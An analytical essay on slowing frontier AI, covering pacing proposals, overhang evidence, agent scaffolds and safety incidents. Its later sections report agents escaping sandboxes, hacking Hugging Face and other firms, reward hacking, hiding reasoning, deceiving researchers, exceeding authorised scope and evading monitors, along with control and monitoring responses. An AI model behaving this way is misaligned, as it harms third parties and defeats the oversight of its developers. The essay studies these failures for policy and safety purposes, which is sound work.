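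Amodei proposes slowing AI progress without stopping model training. Companies would first let outside evaluators work inside them with the same access as employees, because no company will trust a rival's promise to slow down unless someone can check it. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states.

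### Who said no

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX supported Amodei's essay, but governments were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto also reports that China said Amodei was following a "Cold War playbook", and that the state newspaper Global Times accused him of trying to hold back Chinese AI and shut China out of making the rules.

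The Chinese suspicion has some basis. Amodei wants China to cooperate on pacing, but he also wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from it, and he insists that China not overtake the United States during a slowdown. Beijing could easily see this as a request to stay behind. Amodei would answer that the United States can slow down only while it has a lead.

Others doubted Anthropic's motives. Scientific American notes that the company made its call in June only days after confidentially filing to go public, and that some people saw such warnings as a business strategy. That is a reason to look closely at what the company does, but a warning can be true even if the company profits from it.

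By the end of November, Amodei had made the proposal more concrete. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for laws that would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators inside companies. They would also pace frontier progress and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei again rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because it would deprive people of the benefits of AI and might let authoritarian states develop more advanced AI first.

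Anthropic also adopted a rule that it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making future models more capable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) calls this wholly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models separate the start of runaway self-improvement from a critical level of ability. Six waiting periods add up to 84 days, less than a quarter of the shorter delay that Amodei had asked for in September. The real delay would probably be smaller, because Anthropic can continue its research with older models while it waits. Amodei describes the rule as an experiment and a first small step, and a law could set a longer period for every company.

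### Would a delay hold?

In the discussion below his essay in 2023, Christiano wrote that it would be safest not to build powerful AI for a very long time. But anyone who held off alone would fall far behind, so countries would need to coordinate closely.

The commenters disagreed about how hard that would be. One pointed out that very few countries have nuclear weapons, even though they are useful, and that the United States, the European Union and China can put a lot of pressure on everyone else. A government that believed AI might kill everyone would also have reason to ban it at home whatever its neighbours did. Another replied that advanced AI could make an economy 10 to 10,000 times larger in a decade, so a small country that broke the agreement might become the world's leading economic power.

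Christiano was fairly optimistic about limiting AI. He thought it might not be much harder than limiting nuclear weapons, but that countries would have to do somewhat better than they had with those. He also thought a limit on model size would be easier to enforce than a ban on reinforcement learning. Developers can get similar results by other methods, so inspectors enforcing a ban would have to watch how people use AI everywhere, whereas a size limit mostly requires them to watch large training runs.

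Getting companies to agree is another difficulty. The Internet Governance Project (2026) thinks an agreement is unlikely if it requires companies to share data and perhaps give up a competitive advantage. The companies' public support for an essay in September suggests they are more willing than that, but supporting an essay doesn't require them to do either.

Lifland (2026), who works at the AI Futures Project, doubts in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that a year or two of research would be enough to align superintelligent AI with high confidence. He thinks it would take many years, which a slowdown in the United States alone couldn't provide because the American lead over China is much shorter. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused, he would have the United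 States resume as slowly as it could without losing its lead.

Lifland's plan is less reckless than it sounds, because if negotiations failed, the United States would lose part of its lead but could start again. Amodei's plan requires less and is more likely to attract support, but it achieves little if the research takes ten years. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race for superintelligence by racing itself, even if it also encourages them to be safer. So far the two governments have agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomes it, but it doesn't limit anyone's training.

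Opponents of delay can also raise the objection in Christiano's footnote that people will waste the time if they don't have the dangerous systems to study. This objection is weaker than it was in 2023 because researchers now have agents that cheat, cooperate in secret and break into other companies' computers. But some dangers may appear only in more capable systems, and the agents of 2026 could turn out to be like the bacteria in Amodei's comparison. His plan partly addresses this problem, since models would continue to improve while people studied them. A complete pause would not, although it would let researchers finish learning from the systems they already have.

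### Slowing down on Christiano's own terms

Christiano and Amodei reach different conclusions, but both think that time is most useful when people have powerful systems to study. Someone who accepted Christiano's argument when he made it could therefore favour slowing down in 2026 on the same principle, because the period he wanted to save time for has begun.

If a day in the future is worth no more than a day now, and the clawback is still 0.5, each day of acceleration loses half a day's worth of preparation, and each day of delay gains the same amount. The clawback for agents has probably fallen as well, since companies no longer neglect them. The footnote's complaint about "apparently-misguided" research is also much weaker if researchers spend the extra time on the agents themselves. People can then explore agents and buy time at the same time, by studying existing systems while holding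 back on stronger ones.

But Christiano also expected the value of a day to double several more times. If a day in 2028 will be worth two days in 2026, then by his argument people should still save time for later, and the same could be true again in 2028. At some point AI may become too capable for people to correct, and extra days after that are worth nothing. People should slow down shortly before that point, when they can learn the most from the systems and still control them. Amodei thinks that point could be months away. Someone who thinks it is ten years away can accept everything else he says about the value of time and still prefer to wait.

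## Whether holding back stores up faster progress

A slowdown gains less time than it seems to if progress then speeds up to compensate. People who warn of this usually talk about an "overhang", but they use the word for two different things, and we can't learn much about one from evidence about the other.

A hardware overhang builds up when a policy stops companies from training larger models while chips keep getting cheaper. Suppose the price of computing halves every two years and a ban lasts six years. When the ban ends, the same budget buys eight times as much computing power, so companies can jump straight to much larger models. An agent overhang, such as Christiano's "dry tinder", builds up when models improve but few people do the engineering that would let them act.

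A policy can increase one overhang while reducing the other. If governments ban larger training runs, engineers will probably work harder on building agents from existing models, which reduces the agent overhang while the hardware overhang grows. If researchers avoid work on agents, the agent overhang grows even if training of larger models continues.

### When a pause would backfire

Zach Stein-Perlman's *Cruxes for overhang* (AI Impacts, 2023) lists four considerations that determine whether limiting training would lead to faster progress later.

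The most basic question is whether a leading company that resumes larger training runs will catch up to where it would have been without the pause or continue at its old rate from where it stopped. Stein-Perlman thinks the answer is somewhere in between, but he doesn't know where. If a company recovers a fraction *f* of a pause that lasts *t* years, the pause delays it by (1 − *f*) × *t* years, so a two-year pause with *f* at 0.5 delays it by one year. This fraction is the mirror image of Christiano's clawback, since it measures how much of a delay is later lost.

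The same fraction determines whether a company that pauses alone permanently loses its lead. The company soon regains its position if *f* is close to 1. If *f* is close to 0, it falls behind for good, but there is hardly any overhang. Opponents of a pause therefore can't fully argue both that pausing forfeits the lead and that faster progress afterwards will make up for the pause.

To estimate the fraction, Stein-Perlman suggests asking how much weaker a model of GPT-4's size would have been if someone had trained it in 2018. If it would have been nearly as good as GPT-4, computing power limits progress, and a company that suddenly got more could catch up quickly. If it would have been much weaker, progress depends on ideas and experience that take time to gather. He also expects a very large training run to go better for a company that did one a tenth of the size a year earlier, which makes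 a full recovery less likely.

How the limit ends matters too. A limit that lasts, and that nobody can evade, releases no overhang. The danger comes from a limit that ends suddenly because it expires, a court strikes it down, or a government lifts it for fear of a rival's progress. Stein-Perlman therefore prefers a limit that rises gradually, or safety tests for large training runs, to one that expires.

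His third consideration is that AI progress drives further progress. Better models bring in revenue, investors and talented staff, and they help with research. They may also frighten the public into demanding restrictions, but he expects them to speed up progress on balance. A pause interrupts this process, so companies should find it harder to catch up than one would predict from the price of chips alone.

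The last is how bad a delayed burst of progress would be. Two years of steady progress and two years of none followed by a jump could bring people to the same level on the same day, but the jump would leave them no time with the systems in between. Like Christiano, Stein-Perlman thinks time is most valuable when powerful systems exist to study, so he counts the jump as worse. This comparison assumes that companies recover all of the lost progress, though. If they recover only half of it at first, the jump is smaller and people also gain some time.

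Some ways of slowing AI store up very little faster progress for later. If a policy makes computing more expensive or slows the spread of ideas, companies don't have a growing stock of cheap computing power to use when the policy ends.

### The search for precedents

If pauses usually lead to rapid catching up, there should be examples in other technologies. Jeffrey Heninger looked for them in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023). He checked several hundred graphs from 21 case studies of sudden technological progress and the 135 entries of the Performance Curve Database, which mostly record a technology's cost and output over time. He found no good example of a clear upward trend followed by a pause with an outside cause, then rapid growth back to the old trend because the technology's inputs had kept improving.

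The closest case was the land speed record. It rose steadily until 1939, when the Second World War turned industry to other work. Nobody set a new record until 1947, and gains stayed small until 1963, when a jet-powered car first took the record. Engineers had developed jet engines for military aircraft in the meantime, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. Two years of very fast progress followed the first jet-powered record, but the record did not quite reach the old trend and soon stalled again. Heninger adds that few people spent much money on the record. If it had mattered more, someone might have fitted a jet engine to a car earlier and spread the gains over more years.

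Progress in optical cables matches the shape of the graph better, because it paused and then returned fully to the trend. But the pause came from the technology itself, since engineers needed three improvements at once before the next generation of cables would work. American Prohibition did have an outside cause and a definite end, but Heninger found no usable data on the cost of making alcohol before and after it. People also drank less afterwards than before, which does not suggest a sudden fall in cost.

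Heninger offers three explanations, which he calls speculative. First, governments rarely lift a ban completely. In 1974, for example, the American National Academy of Sciences halted experiments that combine DNA from different organisms, and strict guidelines replaced the halt a year later. Second, a ban drives away investors and talented people, who may not return when it ends. Third, a ban can slow progress in the technology's inputs. Makers of very fast cars buy almost none of the world's jet engines, but AI companies are among the main customers for the chips they use, so a ban on AI would probably slow progress in chips too.

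A reader replied that AI may differ from most of these technologies. Many of them depended on research into the technology itself, which stopped during the pause. AI may depend mainly on computing power, which would keep getting cheaper even if companies paused their largest training runs.

The land speed record supports this reply. It is the only case in which an important input improved for unrelated reasons during the pause, and the only one in which progress then jumped. How closely AI resembles this case depends on what the ban covers. If governments forbid only larger training runs, companies will still buy chips to run their existing models, and chipmakers will have good reason to make better ones. A ban on most uses of AI would remove much of that demand.

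The several hundred graphs are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because a graph can show an overhang only if something outside the technology stopped its progress while its inputs improved. Heninger describes very few such cases. Readers suggested the naval treaties between the world wars as an example, since they limited battleships until 1936. The American fleet then grew several times larger, but the Second World War would explain most of that growth without any overhang. The search gives us some reason to doubt that AI would fully catch up after a pause, but we can't use it to estimate how much of the lost time AI would make up.

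### How much a scaffold adds to a model

None of these precedents applies directly to agents. For agents, the question is how much more people could get out of an existing model, and experiments can answer part of it.

Voyager, the Minecraft agent, is a useful early case because its builders removed its parts one at a time. The full agent proposed tasks suited to its current abilities, checked whether it had completed them and saved successful programs for later use. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) report in *Voyager* that it found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting. It found 93% fewer when they replaced its sequence of tasks with a random one, and 73% fewer when they removed the self-checking.

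The choice of model also mattered, with GPT-4 finding 5.7 times as many items as GPT-3.5 in the same scaffold. By comparison, the 73% drop without self-checking means that self-checking multiplied the number of items by about 3.7, and the 93% drop with a random sequence of tasks means that a planned sequence multiplied it by about 14. The factor of 14 probably exaggerates what good planning adds, because a random sequence sends the agent to find diamonds before it has the tools to mine them.

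Wang and colleagues also gave Voyager's saved programs to Auto-GPT, which had failed every attempt at four unfamiliar tasks without them. With the programs, it completed three of the four tasks at least once in three attempts at each. This slightly supports part of Christiano's argument, that later builders need not repeat work on agents that someone has already done.

Later that year, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) proposed a common unit for such gains. Suppose a scaffold raises the score of a model trained with computing power *C*, and training a model to reach the higher score without the scaffold would have taken computing power *C′*. The compute-equivalent gain is *C′*/*C*. A gain of 5 means the scaffold improved the score as much as training with five times the computing power would have.

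Davidson and colleagues' main example of an agent is LATS, which explores several possible next steps, tests them and learns from the failures. On a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 inside LATS beat GPT-4 without it. They estimate that GPT-4's training took about 10 times as much computing power as GPT-3.5's, so LATS improved GPT-3.5 by more than a 10-fold increase in training computing would have. However, LATS can use 80 times as much computing per problem, because it can sample five options at each of eight steps and call the model twice for each option (5 × 8 × 2). That may be worthwhile for a company that wants one difficult answer, but it may be too expensive for one that serves millions of users.

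Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and they warn that researchers tend to publish the comparisons that flatter their methods. They also found that larger models often benefit more from such techniques than smaller ones. This counts against the idea that early work uses up the easy gains, because new ones will keep appearing if each new model makes new scaffolds worthwhile.

By 2026 a simple scaffold got most of the available performance out of a model, at least on METR's tasks. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares its own general scaffolds with the products that Anthropic and OpenAI had built for programmers. One of METR's scaffolds, ReAct, does little more than let the model act, see the result and act again. METR repeatedly drew random samples from its results. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. With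 GPT-5, Codex beat METR's other scaffold in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and quadrupling Claude Code's budget hardly changed its result.

*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the recent improvement in everyday use came from Claude Code and Codex, and that METR's chart misses this improvement. Someone from METR replied in the comments that METR had tested both. The objection may still be partly right because, as METR notes, its agents work alone, whereas programmers usually check on Claude Code and correct it as it works.

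Other comparisons have found large effects. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues examined 18 models on a public leaderboard that runs many of them in more than one scaffold. In the strongest cases, switching from a general scaffold to one built for the task gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. They estimate that better algorithms cut the cost of running AI about tenfold a year, so such a switch is worth roughly two years of progress. But the same switch improved some models' results and worsened others', and some scaffolds may work well only on the test they were built for.

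The two sets of results can both be right. METR compared competent general scaffolds on long programming tasks. Gundlach and colleagues compared one particular general scaffold with specialised ones on many kinds of task, and measured both cost and accuracy. A poor or unsuitable scaffold can waste much of a model's ability. Once the scaffold is reasonably good, further work on it may add much less, except in specialised jobs.

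### One model with two scores

The most striking recent figures come from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best scores in September 2026 were 62.7% in ARC Prize's Standard scaffold and 99.9% in another, called the Provider Adapter. Both results are for the same model and came out on the same day, so the gap might seem to show that the Standard scaffold left more than a third of Astra's ability unused.

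The headline figures come from different settings for how hard the model thinks. At the same setting, the gap is between 36 and 81 percentage points, and the better scaffold is always cheaper:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |

The scaffolds differ in what the model can retain. The Standard scaffold carries forward only the notes Astra writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses conversations that outgrow the available space.

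In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI had already described how these two features affected Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI said the official scaffold discarded Sol's reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. With both features on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote only a sixth as much text. OpenAI trains its models with these features and uses them in ChatGPT and Codex.

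The gap isn't simply an overhang, because OpenAI had already done the engineering and built it into its products. The Standard scaffold removes a kind of memory that the model learned to rely on, much as an exam might forbid students to keep their rough working between questions. ARC Prize does this deliberately, to compare models from different companies under identical conditions.

A score of 99.9% also can't show how much further scaffolds could improve, because it leaves almost no room for a better scaffold to score higher, even if that scaffold might help on harder problems. The model also contributed a great deal, since Sol had scored only 7.8% with the official scaffold.

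The gap still matters for people who estimate what AI can do from published scores. Anyone who knew only the Standard result would have seriously underestimated the product available to customers. Christiano hoped to prevent this mistake by sharing information about what agents can do, and people can make it even when no overhang exists.

### Has progress slowed since the money came?

Christiano guessed that for each day gained, half a day would be lost later. If companies' spending on agents since 2023 quickly used up a stock of easy gains, progress should have slowed by now.

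AI progress has sped up. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that the length of the tasks AI could complete had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. In a year, the slower rate multiplies task length by 3.6 and the faster one by 17. METR later lowered some recent values by up to 20%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a doubling time of about four months, which multiplies task length by 8 in a year, still more than twice the 3.6 from the rate since 2019.

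Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds the same pattern in its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score grew by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. Epoch's later figures show no slowdown up to September 2026. METR's newest measurements are less reliable, partly because agents cheat on its tasks, so it is useful that Epoch's index shows the same pattern.

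The record is evidence against a simple story in which people used up the easy gains within a year or two and then had to wait for slower advances. It fits better with the feedback that Stein-Perlman described. If that feedback is strong enough, it would make the clawback negative.

But the record doesn't refute Christiano, because his claim compares the actual world with one we can't observe, in which people invested less in agents at the start. Suppose new training methods would have raised Epoch's rate from 8 points a year to 20, but the loss of easy gains lowered it by 5. We would see only a rise from 8 to 15, which would hide the loss. The 20 and the 5 are invented, but the trend doesn't rule them out. Reasoning models trained on checkable answers appeared in late 2024, so a large new source of progress arrived at about the right time.

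The rapid progress since 2024 might also be the sudden use of an overhang, with the slowdown still to come once it runs out. This defence gets weaker each year that progress stays fast, but it can't fail outright because Christiano gave no date by which later progress should slow. That makes it less useful as a guide to policy.

METR's chart is also weak evidence about scaffolds. METR has mostly used a few general ones, so the rise in its chart comes largely from the models, including the training that taught them to work as agents. Christiano was thinking mainly of better scaffolds, and the easy gains from those could have run out in 2024 without showing up in the chart.

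### Data that would tell the explanations apart

The most direct test would put an old model into new scaffolds. Suppose GPT-4 completes 5% of a set of tasks in the best scaffold of 2023. Completing 40% in the best scaffold of 2026 would mean that a large agent overhang existed when Christiano wrote, while completing 8% would mean that most of the later gains came with later models. Someone would first have to adapt the new scaffold to the old model, because a scaffold that helps one model can harm another, as Gundlach and colleagues found. They say their data do not cover a long enough period to show how scaffolds have improved or how much more they could improve.

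A companion test would give the agent training of 2026 to a model of GPT-4's size and age. A large improvement would mean that the neglected gains were in training, as habryka expected, and that people improving scaffolds in 2023 were using up a fairly small part of the overhang.

Researchers could also compare progress across fields. If early effort uses up easy gains, agents should now be improving more slowly in programming, where companies invested early, than in fields they took up later. But programs are unusually easy to check automatically, so training may keep working well there for longer. Spending figures would help separate the two effects. If each doubling of the money spent on programming agents led to a smaller improvement, the easy gains would be running out even if total progress stayed fast. Companies have these figures but rarely publish them.

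A pause by a single company could test whether it later makes up the lost progress. OpenAI interrupted some of its training in the summer and autumn of 2026, but only briefly, and a delay of a few weeks is hard to detect in the measurements. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, its best estimate of the model's time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. The top of that range is 4.7 times the bottom, or 2.2 doublings, which is more than six months of progress even at the fast rate. A clear test would require a company to stop for about a year while its rivals continued, and the rivals' models could then be used to estimate roughly how much progress it had missed.

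## What early work with agents has taught

Christiano thought what people learn from agents probably matters more than the timing of progress. This is easier to check than his clawback, because people have tested many agents since 2023, and companies and governments have responded to what agents did. What people learn reduces the risk only if somebody acts on it for long enough. Experience with agents also bears on the other claim in his footnote, that the alignment research of 2023 was misdirected if agents pose new risks.

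### From a pilot study to a delayed release

ARC published its first update on its tests of GPT-4 and Claude on 17 March 2023, according to METR's website. That August, ARC Evals released a fuller report, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, which it described as a pilot study for the kind of testing that safe development would require. ARC Evals argued that such measurements might help people plan security, monitoring and alignment work.

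The agents failed most of the tasks, so the results gave nobody an urgent reason to act, but the method had more influence. TakeOverBench is a website that tracks dangerous abilities. Its *RepliBench* page describes a later test with 86 tasks in 20 groups, which include passing an identity check, obtaining computing power, evading detection and launching a successor agent. The site takes its definition of self-copying from the 2023 paper on extreme risks that Christiano coauthored.

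TakeOverBench lists a score of 68% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. The agents of 2023 would presumably have scored much lower, although the tasks are too different to compare directly. But TakeOverBench also notes that it has gone 13 months without an update, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now several generations old, so readers can learn little from this score about how well current agents could copy themselves.

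Developers have also added dangers from agents to their rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers loss of control and has sections on detecting serious incidents, reporting them outside the company and consulting external experts.

Tests seem to affect a company's actions most directly when the company has decided beforehand how to respond to a bad result. OpenAI had already required stronger safeguards, even during development, for any model that reached its "Critical" level of ability. In August 2026, its early tests of Astra could not rule out that the model had reached that level in hacking, according to a company statement in an article that Rep. Ted Lieu's office posted online. OpenAI then slowed Astra's development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing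 one of its models because of the model's hacking ability.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains how the company reached a firmer conclusion, rating Astra as Critical two days before it began to release the model. Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test too, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts also watched it build working attacks on a well-protected browser and operating system.

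This is good evidence for Christiano's view, since the company measured a danger and added protections before customers had the model. But OpenAI decided to slow down less than three weeks after it discovered that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and it gave both the test result and the attack as reasons. It is hard to know whether the test result alone would have been enough.

OpenAI based a new test on the attack. It took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and added tempting targets nearby, so that an agent could try to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do this in 56% of runs, and that Astra never did.

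Experience with one model had apparently helped OpenAI improve the next, but the improvement was less reliable than the drop from 56% to zero suggests. OpenAI had trained Astra specifically to respect limits on its access, and a model that passes one test of this can still fail another. Later the same month, OpenAI held back Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it didn't stay within its authorised scope well enough.

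### What the pauses changed

Most of the developers' pauses in 2026 lasted only weeks.

| Response | When it began | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic freezes changes to its training environments | April | About a month |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | After the July attack | Two weeks |
| OpenAI holds its largest planned training run | After the July attack | Until 28 August |
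| Anthropic pauses higher-risk training environments | After the July disclosures | Several weeks, and longer for some |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | September | Until 1 October |
| OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra | September | For good, but GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November |

The changes companies made during a pause may matter more than its length. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped using its leading models in research wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access, and checked each kind of work before letting it resume. It also expanded its monitoring. Detectors now examine a model's internal activity at every token, the small piece of text a model produces in one step. When they flag something, more powerful automated systems examine the agent's reasoning and actions.

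OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes of this system raising a concern. In the most serious cases, staff have another 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false, and OpenAI expects them to stop the work if they can't. A response this fast would have made a large difference in July, when OpenAI didn't realise for 12 days that its agents had reached the internet. OpenAI introduced similar monitoring for Astra's users in September, so this change has outlasted the pause.

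People at OpenAI already had the information, so better measurement would probably not have brought these changes much sooner. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and cases of forbidden internet access, 46 days before agents began extracting private data from Hugging Face. OpenAI admits that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It needed a way to get such observations to someone with the authority to stop the tests.

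Anthropic acted on some warnings before any public incident. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how, in February, Anthropic staff noticed a model in training writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that never mentioned one. The model had apparently learned to do this from other tasks that did mention a reviewer. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the tasks. By spring, the company was producing training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise, faster than it could check them. It also discovered that some training had accidentally rewarded or penalised models for their written reasoning, which can teach them to hide that reasoning.

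The company therefore froze changes to its training environments for about a month. It found problems in more than 10% of those in use and fixed each one before using it again. This is a better example of early measurement leading to action than any of the pauses after the attack, but it didn't fully solve the problem. Human reviewers dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training. Anthropic also focused on training and paid too little attention to tests that outside companies ran.

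In August, Anthropic found a fourth break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January. The same outside company had built the test environments in all four cases. If anyone had examined the January run promptly, they could have learned, before newer models used such environments, that a supposedly isolated one was connected to the internet. Anthropic had missed the case in its first search of about 141,000 runs. It then searched about 481 million records, passed 9.2 million of them to Claude for closer review, and found nothing else as serious.

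After Anthropic began investigating, it also paused tests by outsiders and its higher-risk training environments. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary from outside the company, describes the pause in hacking tests as minor and the pause in training as more important, though apparently smaller than OpenAI's training pause. Most of this work had resumed under new rules by the end of August.

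The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI used its September pause in training to have teams of agents try to escape from their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed before training resumed on 1 October. They also found a flaw, since fixed, in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. In this case, pausing training and doing more work with agents were complementary.

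METR and Redwood Research also tested OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026 and reported in October that they had found several more weaknesses. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its product safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so a thorough search could find more cases than the well-known ones.

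OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is closest to what Christiano hoped for, because internal tests revealed a problem before the public had the model. Bloomberg quotes OpenAI as saying that the model was not good enough at staying within its authority or at telling users what work it had done. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a harsher Wall Street Journal account, in which the model tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers.

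InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, which replaced the withheld GPT-6.1, was the first model OpenAI released to the public with a "High" rating for its ability to speed up AI development. In response, the company expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests. Withholding GPT-6.1 kept an unreliable model from customers, but it doesn't seem to have slowed OpenAI's progress for long.

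### A dropped promise and a voluntary accord

Anthropic used to have a rule that could have required longer pauses. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's old commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if they outran its safety procedures. Anthropic removed this commitment in February 2026.

Anthropic seems to have changed the rule mainly because it expected its competitors to continue. The person who led the change had argued for it for about a year, and the company had always reserved the right to revise the rule if other developers didn't make similar promises. New evidence that agents were dangerous would have addressed the concern about competitors only if it had also persuaded them to stop. Six months later, after its models had broken into real companies' systems, Anthropic paused some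 training anyway. A company can therefore pause without having promised to, but without a promise it can also decide for itself when the danger has passed.

The American government began to respond before the attack on Hugging Face. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says that in June President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine leading models before release. The law firm thinks he was reacting to the models' hacking abilities. If so, knowledge of AI's abilities influenced policy without a disaster, as Christiano had expected.

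After the summer's incidents, many people called for stricter rules. Lawmakers called for measures to reduce the risks, and one proposal was an AI Kill Switch Act. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence instead. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists its four layers of control:

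1. Each company monitors its models during training and use, partly to prevent them from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and corrects any problems.
3. An outside auditor assesses the controls independently.
4. An independent committee of the company's board reviews the audits and makes sure that managers fix what the auditors find.

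Knowledge about agents clearly influenced the first of these. A developer that took all four seriously would have been less likely to miss the warnings that OpenAI missed in May and June. But the accord has no formal means of enforcement, and Trump called it only "morally binding". The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has more power over the companies. It is investigating several of them for unfair or deceptive practices, but it can apply only existing laws.

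The companies have made the accord more specific since October. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they agreed at a meeting on 3 December to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year. They also committed to minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" to have their board committees meet by the same date. In early December none of these deadlines had passed, so it was too early to know how many companies would meet them.

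Christiano was right that governments respond to what AI can already do. Whether earlier measurement would have produced stronger rules is much less clear, because by September the White House had plenty of evidence that agents were dangerous and still chose self-regulation. Trump rejected a slowdown because he feared losing a race. A more accurate test of agents would not have removed that fear and might even have strengthened it, since evidence that a model is dangerous is often also evidence that it is powerful.

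### What the research of 2023 prepared people for

Alignment research in 2023 focused largely on reward hacking, deception and the oversight of models more capable than their overseers. If that research was misdirected, we would expect the failures of 2026 to have had other causes and its methods to have been of little use.

Reward hacking fits the older research best. OpenAI notes that it was studying the problem a decade ago, and its investigation found reward hacking in the training of the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. In one task, an agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site so that it showed a particular time. The site had no way to set the time, so the agent searched its surroundings, found that its browser had unusually high privileges, used them to take full control of the computer, and changed the time. Training rewarded it for this, which made similar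 behaviour more likely.

Anthropic tested the connection in a controlled experiment. Its researchers trained a model of the same class as its Opus products on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. They then put it in simulations based partly on the summer's incidents. Another language model simulated the computer systems, so the trained model's actions could not affect anyone outside.

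The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack other systems, and was willing to tamper with its own reward. It also gave advice on building bioweapons when this would satisfy a grader. In the hacking simulations, several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less, as did the same model before this extra training, so the training is the likely cause. But the researchers deliberately chose flawed environments, so the experiment can't show how much ordinary training contributed to the real incidents.

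Anthropic also found that adding environments designed to teach good behaviour can substantially reduce reward hacking. The diagnosis and part of the remedy therefore came from ideas that alignment researchers already had in 2023.

Deception is less clear-cut. Anthropic first explained its models' break-ins mainly as accidents, because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. It has since withdrawn this explanation for Mythos 5, which uploaded malicious code to PyPI, a public software library, despite considerable evidence that it was on the real internet. Fifteen systems installed the code, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

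Anthropic's researchers tested whether the model's stated belief explained its actions by returning to particular points in the run, changing the evidence and letting the model continue. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but it mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence left no doubt. The researchers also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual results from the run, without what came before. Those copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real.

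Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning the model interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue. This is worse than an honest mistake, but it isn't deceptive alignment as researchers described it in 2023. Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task and no attempt to escape oversight. It concludes that the incidents were more severe versions of failures it had already seen rather than "a new kind of misalignment."

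Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack. It was much less likely to proceed when researchers added clues that it did not. The internal research model stopped once it realised its target was real, but it continued in most reruns.

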